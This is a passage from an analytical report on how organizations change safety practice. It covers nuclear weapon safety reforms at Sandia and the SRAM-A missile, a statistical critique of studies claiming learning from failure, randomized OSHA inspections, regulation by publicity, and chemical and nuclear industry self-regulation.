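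Two more accidents happened during this period. On September 15, 1980, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The director of Livermore later told senators that with a different wind, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl. Three days later, leaking fuel exploded in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The explosion killed an airman and threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

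These accidents seemed to prove Peurifoy right. But after Damascus, the Department of Energy asked the laboratories for material that federal employees could use to reassure the public about nuclear weapons. Sandia produced six documents totaling more than 500 pages, which were little used. The Air Force did improve its firefighting and change its drills for starting bombers' engines. Like Catignani's soldiers, it had not meant to delay reform, but by the late 1980s, according to the security consultant Gordon Moe, it was citing those improvements as a reason not to modify the older weapons.

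### The missile on the bombers

By 1988 the most worrying weapon was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that the Air Force kept loaded on alert bombers. Engineers had warned since 1974 that a fire on a parked bomber, or a crash into one, might scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion. That year the Department of Energy commissioned a review of its safety management after an official there pressed for one, citing the *Challenger* investigation. Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, led the review and found that "attention to safety has waned". He briefed officials in both departments, with little result.

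Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, also sent a letter in early 1989, which nobody answered. His staff had drafted it for the Undersecretary of Energy, but Welber softened the wording and sent it to someone lower down to protect Sandia's relationship with that office.

The turning point came partly by luck. On April 26, 1989, Senator John Glenn of Ohio visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague, and Peurifoy briefed him for half an hour. Glenn asked whether James Watkins, the new Secretary of Energy, knew about the problem. Watkins did not, and Glenn promised to raise it with him. Watkins soon sent for Moe, who remembers him saying that an accident would be "really embarrassing to the President". Moe wanted Peurifoy at the briefing, but Peurifoy's superiors at first refused to let him travel.

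Watkins took the matter to Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, but this led only to another study. In May 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress they were concerned about the SRAM-A. Later that month R. Jeffrey Smith reported in *The Washington Post* that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missiles on alert. The House Armed Services Committee then appointed Drell and two other physicists, John Foster and Charles Townes, to investigate. In June, about two weeks after Smith's story, Cheney ordered the missiles off the bombers, and in December he made the order permanent.

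The physicists' report came out the same month. They were concerned that "serious issues that had been known for at least a decade" had gone unattended, and they found no technical reason to delay putting ENDS in every weapon. They also recommended that independent teams look for faults in each design. They wrote that any dispute should be settled by proof that the weapon was safe, not by a lack of evidence that it was dangerous. NASA's managers had demanded that the engineers who worried about *Challenger* prove it was unsafe.

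The reformers still had not achieved their goals in 1990, when only 52 percent of the stockpile had ENDS and 25 percent had the less sensitive explosive. The SRAM-A was one of several older weapons that did not meet the 1968 criteria. Cheney's order left the SRAM-A missiles in reserve for a crisis, when people would be handling them under great stress.

### Which theory fits

| Episode | Recent accident? | Pressure from Congress or the press? | Result |
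|---|---|---|---|
| New designs, 1968–77 | Yes | Little | New weapons get ENDS |
| Older weapons, 1974–79 | No major one | Little | Studies and a few agreed changes |
| After Grand Forks and Damascus, 1980–85 | Yes | Some | Better firefighting; one modification starts and stops |
| SRAM-A, 1989–90 | No major one | Strong | Missiles come off alert |

The belief that failure drives change explains the end of the airborne flights, and probably the timing of Sandia's first safety review. It explains events after 1980 poorly. Two frightening accidents in one week brought less change to the older weapons than a newspaper story did ten years later. The SRAM-A was then removed without a new accident, which weakens the defense that the earlier two were not bad enough to force change because no plutonium escaped.

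Posen's theory describes 1989 and 1990 well. A dissenting expert supplied the knowledge, and civilians with authority over the military used it to overrule officers. But Posen expects civilians to intervene when a foreign threat grows, and here they acted as the Soviet threat was fading. Safety may generally differ from fighting power in this way, because politicians are freer to worry about accidents when they are less afraid of losing a war.

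Rivalry had mixed effects. The laboratories competed for the military's work, which gave them a reason not to offend it. When the new B77 bomb became too expensive in 1977, Livermore blamed ENDS, but Stevens notes that later reviews attributed the cost to the bomb's many new technologies. Livermore also developed its own safety device and chose it for a new warhead in 1980, so the competition did produce some safety engineering. In 1989 the Department of Energy and the Pentagon quarreled over whether a report to the President should mention the SRAM-A's problems, and Watkins used the dispute to get a new safety committee. The Navy and Army competed with the Air Force for money, but nobody in either service seems to have exposed the problems with the Air Force's missile.

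Rosen's theory explains the new weapons best. Howard founded the department, Stevens and Spray turned a general worry into tasks designers could carry out, and Peurifoy rose high enough to enforce them. About twenty years after the department began, half the stockpile had the new system, which is close to the generation Rosen expects such a change to take. But their authority ended when the military took delivery. Peurifoy could refuse to sign for a new bomb, but he had no say over the careers of generals who kept old ones on alert. Safety staff at an AI company may face a similar limit if they control how the company trains its next model but not what customers do with the last one.

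Without the insiders, Glenn would have had nothing to act on in 1989, and Cheney would have had fewer safe weapons to replace the SRAM-A on the bombers. The SRAM-A would probably have stayed on alert longer if outsiders hadn't intervened, but how much longer depends on whether, and how soon, the end of the Cold War alone would have taken it off alert.

### The end of the Cold War and other explanations

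The House Armed Services Committee's panel called the changes in world politics "revolutionary" and thought they made it easier to give up some military effectiveness for safety. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all the strategic bombers off alert, so the SRAM-A would have come off alert then anyway. On this view, the reformers and their allies got it off alert little more than a year sooner.

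The easing of the Cold War probably made it easier for the Pentagon to take the missiles off alert, but public disclosure explains why it did so in June 1990. The Berlin Wall had been open for six months when the Pentagon decided to keep the missiles on alert, and it reversed that decision within about two weeks of the story in the *Post*. The panel wrote that the missiles came off "following public disclosure of the safety concern".

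New information is another possible cause. In the late 1980s faster computers let the laboratories simulate accidents in three dimensions, and the results showed that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than anyone had thought. The government quickly modified some nuclear artillery shells, a response the panel praised. This shows that the military could fix existing weapons promptly when it accepted that a danger was serious. But the warnings about fire and the SRAM-A were already sixteen years old when the missile came off alert, so new calculations can't be the main reason for its removal.

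Outside pressure did not change the Navy's Trident II missile. In 1983 the Navy had chosen the more sensitive explosive for the missile's W88 warhead, because the safer kind would have meant fewer warheads, smaller explosions or about 10 percent less range. The panel asked the government to reconsider while production was stopped for other reasons, but the Navy kept the explosive. The same physicists were advising the same officials in both cases, at the end of the Cold War. They succeeded against a missile that the Air Force could do without, but not where safety would have reduced the performance of the Navy's missile.

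Stevens credits the SRAM-A decision mostly to persistence, luck and a leak to the press, and dismisses the idea that the laboratory directors brought it about. He was Peurifoy's friend and colleague and spent his career on ENDS, so he had reasons to see the story this way. But the panel, which had no such stake in Sandia's reputation, confirms the two most important facts, that the warnings went back to 1974 and that the missiles stayed on alert until the public learned of them.

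### Careers in safety

The panel also found that the promotion system worked against safety. The service that used a weapon chaired both groups that reviewed it, and most of their members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired the newer safety committee, whose members included two-star officers. The panel called this a "career threatening" conflict of interest. Moffett had made flying a way to become an admiral, but an officer who pressed a safety complaint might harm his chances of promotion.

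Civilians also took risks. Peurifoy received a poor performance rating in 1989, the year he briefed Glenn. Moe's employer did much of its business with the military, and he left the firm after his campaign against the SRAM-A annoyed people there.

Peurifoy retired in April 1991. Later that year Sandia's new president removed a layer of management, so the head of the safety department lost his rank, and put a scientist with no background in weapon safety in charge of a new safety center. In 1994 the government merged the weapon safety committee into another body. Stevens thought the oversight was becoming ineffective. Some of the change followed naturally from the end of new weapon development, and he may have been too attached to the old arrangements. The safety features that Peurifoy and his colleagues had built into the weapons remained after these reorganizations. By 2012, according to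 Peurifoy, every type of weapon in the stockpile met the 1968 limits on accidental nuclear explosions.

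## Do organizations learn from failure without being made to?

Histories like Sandia's can show why people ignored one warning and acted on another, but historians tend to choose cases with dramatic outcomes and good records. Management scholars have tried to avoid this bias by counting every launch, recall or accident in an industry and checking whether organizations that fail do better afterwards. If they do, and nobody forced them to, that supports the theory that organizations learn from failure. Several well-known studies found such learning, but there are serious doubts about the statistics behind some of them.

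### Rocket launches

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), studied the companies and government programs that launch rockets into orbit. Failed launches are easy to count because they are fairly common and hard to hide. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the sample covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. Madsen and Desai used logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate how the odds that a launch failed varied with several factors, including the organization's earlier successes and failures.

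Organizations with more past failures were less likely to fail the next time, while past successes made little difference. Lessons from failure also lasted longer. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year an organization kept 89 percent of what it had learned from a failure, but only 34 percent of what it had learned from a success.

University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) gives Desai's favorite comparison, between two space shuttle flights. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off *Atlantis* during launch and damaged a booster rocket. The flight went well, and NASA did little to investigate. A few months later foam destroyed *Columbia*, and the investigators recommended 29 changes. Desai attributes the different responses to NASA having counted the *Atlantis* flight as a success.

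The comparison also shows that such visible failures are a poor test of whether organizations learn without being made to, because an outside board, rather than NASA's own managers, made the 29 recommendations.

### Airlines and coal mines

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied accidents and lesser safety incidents at US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. For each airline and year, they compared the number of these events over the previous three years with the current rate. Airlines with more events in the previous three years had slightly lower current rates. Each earlier event was associated with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four.

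The variety of causes mattered more. Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had many different causes improved more than airlines whose causes were similar. One executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents at his airline within a year. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the second, mechanics forgot to replace the covers on the engine drives, and both engines lost oil in flight. Because the accidents looked different, the airline investigated further and found that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to keep the flights on time. If both accidents had involved ice, managers might simply have blamed the pilots. The benefit of varied causes was mostly limited to airlines that flew few types of aircraft.

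Airlines and a federal agency both investigate airline accidents, and regulators can order changes, but airlines still don't all respond in the same way. British Airways recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made those changes.

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined fatal accidents in U.S. coal mines from 1983 to 2006. The sample included 938 fatal accidents and 20,864 mines, according to Madsen's university, BYU. After a fatal accident, the risk of another at the same mine was about 85 percent lower for two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident lowered the risk of a fatal one by only 7 percent, for one year. Madsen suspects that the lessons are lost because workers leave, as annual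 turnover in the industry was 37 percent.

### Car recalls

*The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) came closest to comparing learning with and without compulsion. It covers all recalls from 1966 to 1999 by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States. Haunschild and Rhee found more learning after voluntary recalls than after mandated ones, and they attribute this at least partly to companies learning less deeply when a recall is mandated. Some scholars had expected companies to learn more from a recall the government forced on them, because the shock would overcome inertia. Others had expected an order to make managers defensive, so that they would fix the fault and look no further.

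They measured learning as a fall in later mandated recalls, but a voluntary recall can prevent a mandated one without making the next car any better. Suppose a company builds ten defects into its cars every year and the regulator would catch four of them. If the company recalls five of the ten first, the regulator will on average catch only two of the other five. Mandated recalls fall by half, although the company still makes ten defects a year. Drivers benefit because more defects get fixed, but the company has learned to act before the regulator does, which is partly a response to outside pressure.

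The threat was real for much of the period. Mashaw and Harfst write in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that the US auto safety regulator had largely given up making new rules by the mid-1980s and was aggressively recalling defective cars instead.

Mandated and voluntary recalls also tend to involve different defects and companies. In *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, Rupp and Taylor (2002) studied the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998. The government tended to initiate larger but less hazardous recalls, of older models and at financially weak companies, while manufacturers were more likely to initiate inexpensive ones. A weak company may have less money to improve its cars, and a defect in an old model may reveal little about the models the company is designing now. Either could make mandated recalls look less instructive than they are.

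Even a voluntary recall may involve outside pressure. In *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, Astvansh, Wang and Shi call a recall voluntary if the company starts it before the regulator opens an investigation. They tracked 22 car manufacturers monthly from June 2009 to December 2020. More news coverage of the safety of a company's cars led to more voluntary recalls, especially when the coverage was negative. The effect appeared only for severe defects, and not for mandated recalls.

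General Motors is an example of what can happen without outside pressure. The US government found that the company had known about its faulty ignition switches as early as 2004. The regulator considered investigating in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. GM did not recall the cars until 2014, and it later agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal charge.

Haunschild and Rhee may still be right that companies think harder about problems they choose to confront. A better test would count all defects, or crashes caused by defects, because a company can't lower those counts just by recalling cars sooner. Later research has not settled the matter. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a study of food recalls, describes the earlier findings on learning from recalls as mixed.

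### Learning in random data

A deeper objection concerns the statistical method. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, noticed that studies based on company records usually found learning from failure, whereas researchers who watched people at work found very little. They suspected that a standard regression was producing some of the learning. In a simple form, it is

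*Failure*ₜ = α + β₁*S*ₜ₋₁ + β₂*F*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

Here *Failure*ₜ is 1 if attempt *t* fails and 0 if it succeeds, *S*ₜ₋₁ and *F*ₜ₋₁ are the numbers of successes and failures before that attempt, and *e*ₜ is random error. If β₂ is negative, each earlier failure seems to make a later failure less likely, which researchers take as evidence of learning.

A series of ten attempts is enough to show the problem. In this one, every fifth attempt fails:

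| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier successes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Earlier failures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The failure rate is one in five both before and after the first failure, so nobody has learned anything. But the equation that best fits these numbers is

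*Failure* = −0.2 + 0.2*S* − 0.8*F*

Taken at face value, it means that each failure cuts the chance of another by 80 percentage points.

The reason is that each failure ends a run of attempts with the same number of earlier failures. The first five attempts all have zero earlier failures, and the fifth fails. The failure in each run therefore comes when the count of successes is highest, so successes seem to raise the risk. But the failure rate over the whole series isn't rising, and the equation can fit both facts only if β₂ is negative, so that each new failure cancels the risk that successes seemed to add.

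Bennett and Snyder showed the same thing with random data. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of what had happened before. Six of the attempts failed. The table shows two regressions on this series, with standard errors in brackets.

| | True value | Counting successes only | Counting successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (α) | 0.01 | 0.0094 (0.0061) | 0.0454 (0.0205) |
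| Each earlier success (β₁) | 0 | 0.000007 (0.00001) | 0.00014 (0.00006) |
| Each earlier failure (β₂) | 0 | not included | −0.0311 (0.0137) |

The regression on successes alone correctly shows almost no effect. When failures are counted too, each earlier failure appears to lower the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, even though the true chance was only 1 percent throughout.

Both false effects also pass the usual test of significance. Researchers divide a coefficient by its standard error and treat a result beyond 1.96 in either direction as significant, because chance should produce one only 5 percent of the time. For failures, the result is −0.0311/0.0137, or about −2.3. But the test assumes that the effect of a random shock eventually dies out, and in a running total, every shock is permanent. Econometricians call this the unit root problem. When Bennett and Snyder repeated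 the simulation 1,000 times, about half the results were beyond 1.96. Neither more data nor a higher failure rate helped.

### A better test, on liver transplants

Bennett and Snyder recommend counting only the failures among the last few attempts and leaving out the successes:

*Failure*ₜ = α + β(*Failure*ₜ₋₁ + … + *Failure*ₜ₋ₙ) + *e*ₜ

A window of fixed length stops the count from growing forever, and dropping the successes removes the false slope. In simulated data with a 10 percent failure rate, a window of five attempts gave an average estimate of zero when there was no learning. When each failure in the window lowered the risk by one percentage point, the estimated effect was the right size.

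They then ran the old regression on US records of 41,704 liver transplants at 99 hospital centers, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. Each earlier death seemed to lower the risk for a later patient by 0.17 percentage points. But when they replaced the real deaths with random ones, the apparent reduction was 0.35 points, about twice as large, even though random deaths can't reflect any learning.

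The better method showed no learning. In a larger sample of 111,619 transplants from 1989 to 2011, a death at one transplant was associated with a risk of death 0.74 percentage points higher at the center's next one. The average risk was about 1.1 percent. The estimate is imprecise, and earlier deaths generally had no effect. The higher risk might reflect a bad period at a center, such as a shortage of experienced staff.

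This result has limits too. Some patients die however well a hospital works, so there may have been nothing to learn from the death. Most changes to safety practice are slow, and a short window would miss a reform that takes a year to design. Bennett and Snyder warn that their result does not rule out learning from failure.

### What is left of the earlier findings

Bennett and Snyder list four studies that use regressions of this general form: Madsen and Desai's on launches, Haunschild and Sullivan's on airlines, Baum and Dahlin's on railroads, and Staats and Gino's on heart surgeons. The criticism affects some of them more than others.

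The critique is most serious for the launch study, which counted both successes and failures. Madsen and Desai gave older experience less weight, so their totals did not simply keep growing, and this may have reduced the problem. But their estimates of how long lessons last come from the same model as the main result, so they are no more reliable. *Take Your Time?* (Desai and Madsen 2022) returned to launch vehicles to study how the timing of an organization's activities affects learning. Rerunning the original data with a window of recent failures would answer the critique more directly.

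The critique applies less to the airline study, which already used a rolling three-year window and did not count successes. That study's main finding also concerns the variety of causes, not the number of failures. Staats and Gino found that individual surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. The flaw biases results in the opposite direction, so it can't easily explain this finding.

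Haunschild and Rhee's recall study isn't on the list, but it belongs to the same tradition of relating performance to accumulated experience. A similar question therefore applies to it, along with the problem that some recalls prevent others.

Researchers can also avoid the flaw by studying how organizations respond to another organization's failure. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) used data on American mines from 2000 to 2014 to examine what happened at other mines in the same state after a disaster, meaning an accident that killed at least five people. Those other mines had not had the accident, so their own records of success and failure could not produce a false effect.

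In the second year after a disaster, the rate of fatal accidents at the other mines was 80 percent lower than average, and the rate of less severe accidents was 18 percent lower. The mines also produced 11 percent less coal per hour of work, and there was some evidence that they employed more managers. The drop in output suggests that the mines changed their daily work, since a written policy alone wouldn't slow the digging. The economists estimated that the lost coal cost about two and a half times as much as the added safety was worth. There were only a few disasters in those years, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

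A mine's own fatal accidents had much less effect. Less severe accidents fell by 14 percent, but neither productivity nor the rate of severe accidents changed significantly, even though inspectors visited more often. This casts doubt on Madsen's 85 percent figure. The two studies cover different years and use different methods, but if fatal accidents usually changed mines that much, the later data should show some sign of it.

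Government inspectors did not visit the other mines more often after a disaster in the state, so extra inspections can't explain why those mines changed. That is some of the best evidence that organizations can learn without being made to. But the mines may also have been responding to outside pressure. Gowrisankaran and colleagues assume that nearby mines have more to lose from an accident after a disaster. They suggest this could be because owners or workers come to think accidents are more likely, or because public outrage leads owners to expect that a future accident will be treated as negligence and penalized. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia in 2010, President Obama said in a eulogy that the owners should answer for their decisions, and prosecutors later charged the company's chief executive. Other mine owners may have responded because they learned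 that their own mines were dangerous or because they saw that they could go to prison.

### Why nurses don't report problems

Accident statistics leave out most failures, because most never become accidents. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for a total of 239 hours. They saw 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, such as a nurse forgetting a patient's medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems that interrupted the work, such as missing supplies, broken equipment or wrong information.

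Nurses dealt with 93 percent of the problems by doing just enough to continue caring for the patient, without telling anyone or looking into the cause. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit. That unit then had less linen, and the people who supplied it never heard about the shortage. Such fixes took an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift.

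Only 7 percent of the responses brought the problem to anyone's attention, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted brief mentions. In one of these cases, a new nurse from intensive care had left a sleeping child on a specialized bed that the intensive care unit needed back. The nurse who received the child called that unit's manager to explain what had gone wrong. She began apologetically, saying she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

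The sample is small, and a third of the observation took place at one hospital. But Tucker and Edmondson had chosen most of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor nursing is an unlikely explanation. The problems weren't especially complicated either. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that caring for each patient takes all the nurses' effort, "so there’s nothing left over", and that the hospitals had no way to learn from individual failures. Nurses were often proud of working around obstacles.

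Employees also stay silent about failures because they fear blame. Bennett and Snyder quote a later article in which Edmondson describes asking executives what share of the failures in their organizations deserve blame. They usually say 2 to 5 percent, but when she asks what share are treated as blameworthy, they say 70 to 90 percent.

Organizations with a reputation for reliability have the same trouble. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) reports interviews with software engineers at an organization expected to handle failures exceptionally well. The engineers mostly learned from failures informally. They had little time, documents were incomplete, and people who remembered earlier failures left the team. The same failures kept happening even though the engineers generally followed the official process.

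### Learning without compulsion

In most of the industries in these accident statistics, outsiders also respond to serious failures. Madsen and Desai point out in a later article, *No Firm Is an Island*, that while companies study another company's accident, regulators and other industry-wide bodies draw their own lessons and press companies to act on them. A fall in accidents could come from either process. The studies of launches, airlines and mines therefore can't show that organizations would have learned as much if left alone.

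The hospital observations come closer to a test, because nobody outside knew about the missing linen or asked the nurses to act. The nurses usually found a quick fix, and the system stayed the same. General Motors had far more serious information and still waited a decade. Admiral Rickover acted on a leaking pipe without being asked by an outsider, so such learning is possible. But he had the authority to change the standard himself, while a nurse who wanted a better linen supply had to persuade another department.

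Tucker and Edmondson's findings are a reason to doubt that failure alone usually changes safety practice, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Running out of linen is a much weaker warning than an explosion, so their findings are consistent with the view that organizations learn only from large failures. To refute that view, a researcher would need a set of serious failures that organizations kept private, which are hard to collect because they are secret.

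Compulsion may not be the only remedy either. Most of the nurses' problems went unreported because reporting them took time and was nobody's job, and a hospital could change both without a regulator's order. The Navy's submarine safety program assigned auditors to look for small failures, although the Navy set up the program only after the *Thresher* sank.

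## Does outside pressure change practice or only paperwork?

When regulators choose workplaces for inspection at random, researchers can separate the effect of outside pressure from that of a recent accident. In a large group, the workplaces chosen have had about as many accidents as the rest, so a later difference between the two probably comes from the inspection.

### Random inspections

California runs its own version of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that regulates workplace safety in the United States. From 1996 to 2006, the California agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but didn't. The inspected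 workplaces afterwards had 9.4 percent fewer injuries, and their injuries cost 26 percent less. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 2 to 18 percent for injuries and 8 to 51 percent for costs.

In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) explained how recordkeeping can distort research on inspections. Most earlier studies had relied on the injury logs that OSHA makes companies keep. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order companies to fill them, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries. After OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled. Levine's team used workers' compensation claims instead, because an inspection gives companies no new reason to change how they record claims.

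The team also looked for harm to the business. About 4.4 percent of inspected firms did not survive until 2006, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimated change in employment was +2.7 percent, with an interval of −0.5 to +5.8 percent, so large job losses are unlikely. The interval for sales was −8.4 to +8.8 percent, which leaves room for a moderate decline. The drop in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

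The US Department of Labor reviewed the study, classed it as nonexperimental and rated it "moderate", though Levine compared it to a clinical trial. The researchers knew which firms the agency had picked but not the full list it had picked from, so they built their comparison group from uninspected firms in the same industry and region. That group may have included firms that the lottery picked but inspectors skipped. However, the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

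The same three researchers then studied a federal program without this weakness. OSHA had used a lottery to pick workplaces for inspection from those with very high injury rates, typically two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, reports that the sample covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, the workplaces picked had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those not picked. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

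Part of the gap between 3 percent and California's 9.4 comes from how closely the agency followed its lottery. Inspectors visited only about 80 percent of the workplaces it picked, and within three years they also visited 24 percent of those it had passed over. If an inspection lowers injuries by *R* percent, the difference between the two groups should be about

0.80*R* − 0.24*R* = 0.56*R*

A difference of 3 percent then means that *R* is about 5.4. This correction is rough because the second group's inspections mostly came later and had less time to take effect. The final version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. One trial produced estimates from 3 to 9 percent, depending partly on how the researchers treated late inspections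 and how many years they counted. It is safer to conclude that inspections prevent some injuries than to rely on any one figure.

Both studies measure the effect of one more inspection in a country where any workplace might be inspected. As Levine acknowledged, they do not measure what companies do because they fear an inspection, so a regulator's total effect could be much larger than 9 percent.

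### Naming violators

Employers' fear of enforcement matters because OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1 percent of the workplaces they covered in 2016. From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices followed a common policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so a company fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, except that its fine led to a press release.

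In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where he teaches, a press release led to 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent. Serious accidents also became less common nearby, so these companies had changed more than their paperwork.

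Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. In a 2017 draft, Johnson gave the figure as "at least 40". The comparison depends on the method, but even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release.

Johnson also found in the draft that workplaces improved only in places with strong unions, whether or not their own workers belonged to one. This helps answer whether mines near a disaster responded to new knowledge or to fear of the consequences, which the coal-mine studies left open. If managers had acted because news of a violation taught them about a hazard, they should have fixed it in places with weak unions too. They seem to have acted where workers could use the bad publicity to demand higher pay or safer conditions. Publicity can also lose a company customers, as when Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer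 a week after OSHA publicized the manufacturer's violations. The American Economic Association warns that press releases may be becoming less effective as unions and local newspapers decline.

### A code without penalties

Companies under public pressure sometimes offer to police themselves. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt.

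Responsible Care had ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, but it required no specific results. A company had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could choose how much and by what means. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress, and no outsider had to check the grade. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the code.

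King and Lenox tested the program with the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each factory's emissions with what they expected from a factory of its size and industry. The data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996.

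Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the program, and members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers did. The difference in pace was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, although that test relied only on the few companies that joined late or left early. They are more confident that the program did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed them down. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so anyone who looked only at members' progress could have mistaken an industry-wide trend for an effect of the program.

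A later study supports the more pessimistic reading. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership in the program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside it.

In a companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership did prevent accidents, by about three a year for every hundred plants, a reduction of 69 percent. The estimate assumes that government pressure over pollution affected accidents only by making companies more likely to join. That is doubtful, because a manager who expects pollution inspectors may also take better care of valves and tanks. A method that matched similar plants showed a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per hundred plants.

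One plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. So a company may follow a trade association's advice on accidents because it saves money, but ignore the advice on pollution. Even a code without penalties can spread useful knowledge among companies that already want it.

From 2005, the association also required members to have outsiders certify their compliance. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found that this rule had no significant effect on accidents. Because accidents are rare, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The rule may also have had little effect because an auditor can check that a company has a procedure without learning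 whether anyone follows it.

Members of Responsible Care could gain from the program without improving their practices. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the program began. King and Lenox describe how such a code can act as a "smoke screen", making careful and careless companies look alike to the public.

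### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry built a much stricter system after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), a panel appointed by President Carter made the recommendation that led to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO is a private organization funded by the plants' owners. Its inspectors visit each site about every two years, and Oil & Gas Journal reports that an inspection takes five to six weeks.

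INPO also uses embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's annual conference where the chief executives see everyone's plants ranked from best to worst. The title of Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the executives' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. Rees judged that self-regulation had succeeded to a surprising degree.

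Rees did not think peer pressure worked alone. King and Lenox quote him calling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that nuclear companies were few and regulation limited competition between them, so their executives had less to lose by helping one another. Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, credits insurance instead. Federal law in effect made the plants insure one another against a major accident, and a plant outside INPO would have found it almost impossible to get coverage. Both explanations involve a penalty that INPO could not have imposed by itself.

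### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO's inspectors could and could not do. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a board committee at the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

| Date | INPO | NRC | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds "clear evidence of declining performance" | | |
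| December 1985 | Gives the plant its lowest rating | | Managers react defensively |
| June 1986 | | Criticizes management; a senior official writes to the chief executive | |
| Autumn 1986 | Raises the rating by one step | Chairman meets the chief executive privately | Reorganizes at the end of the year |
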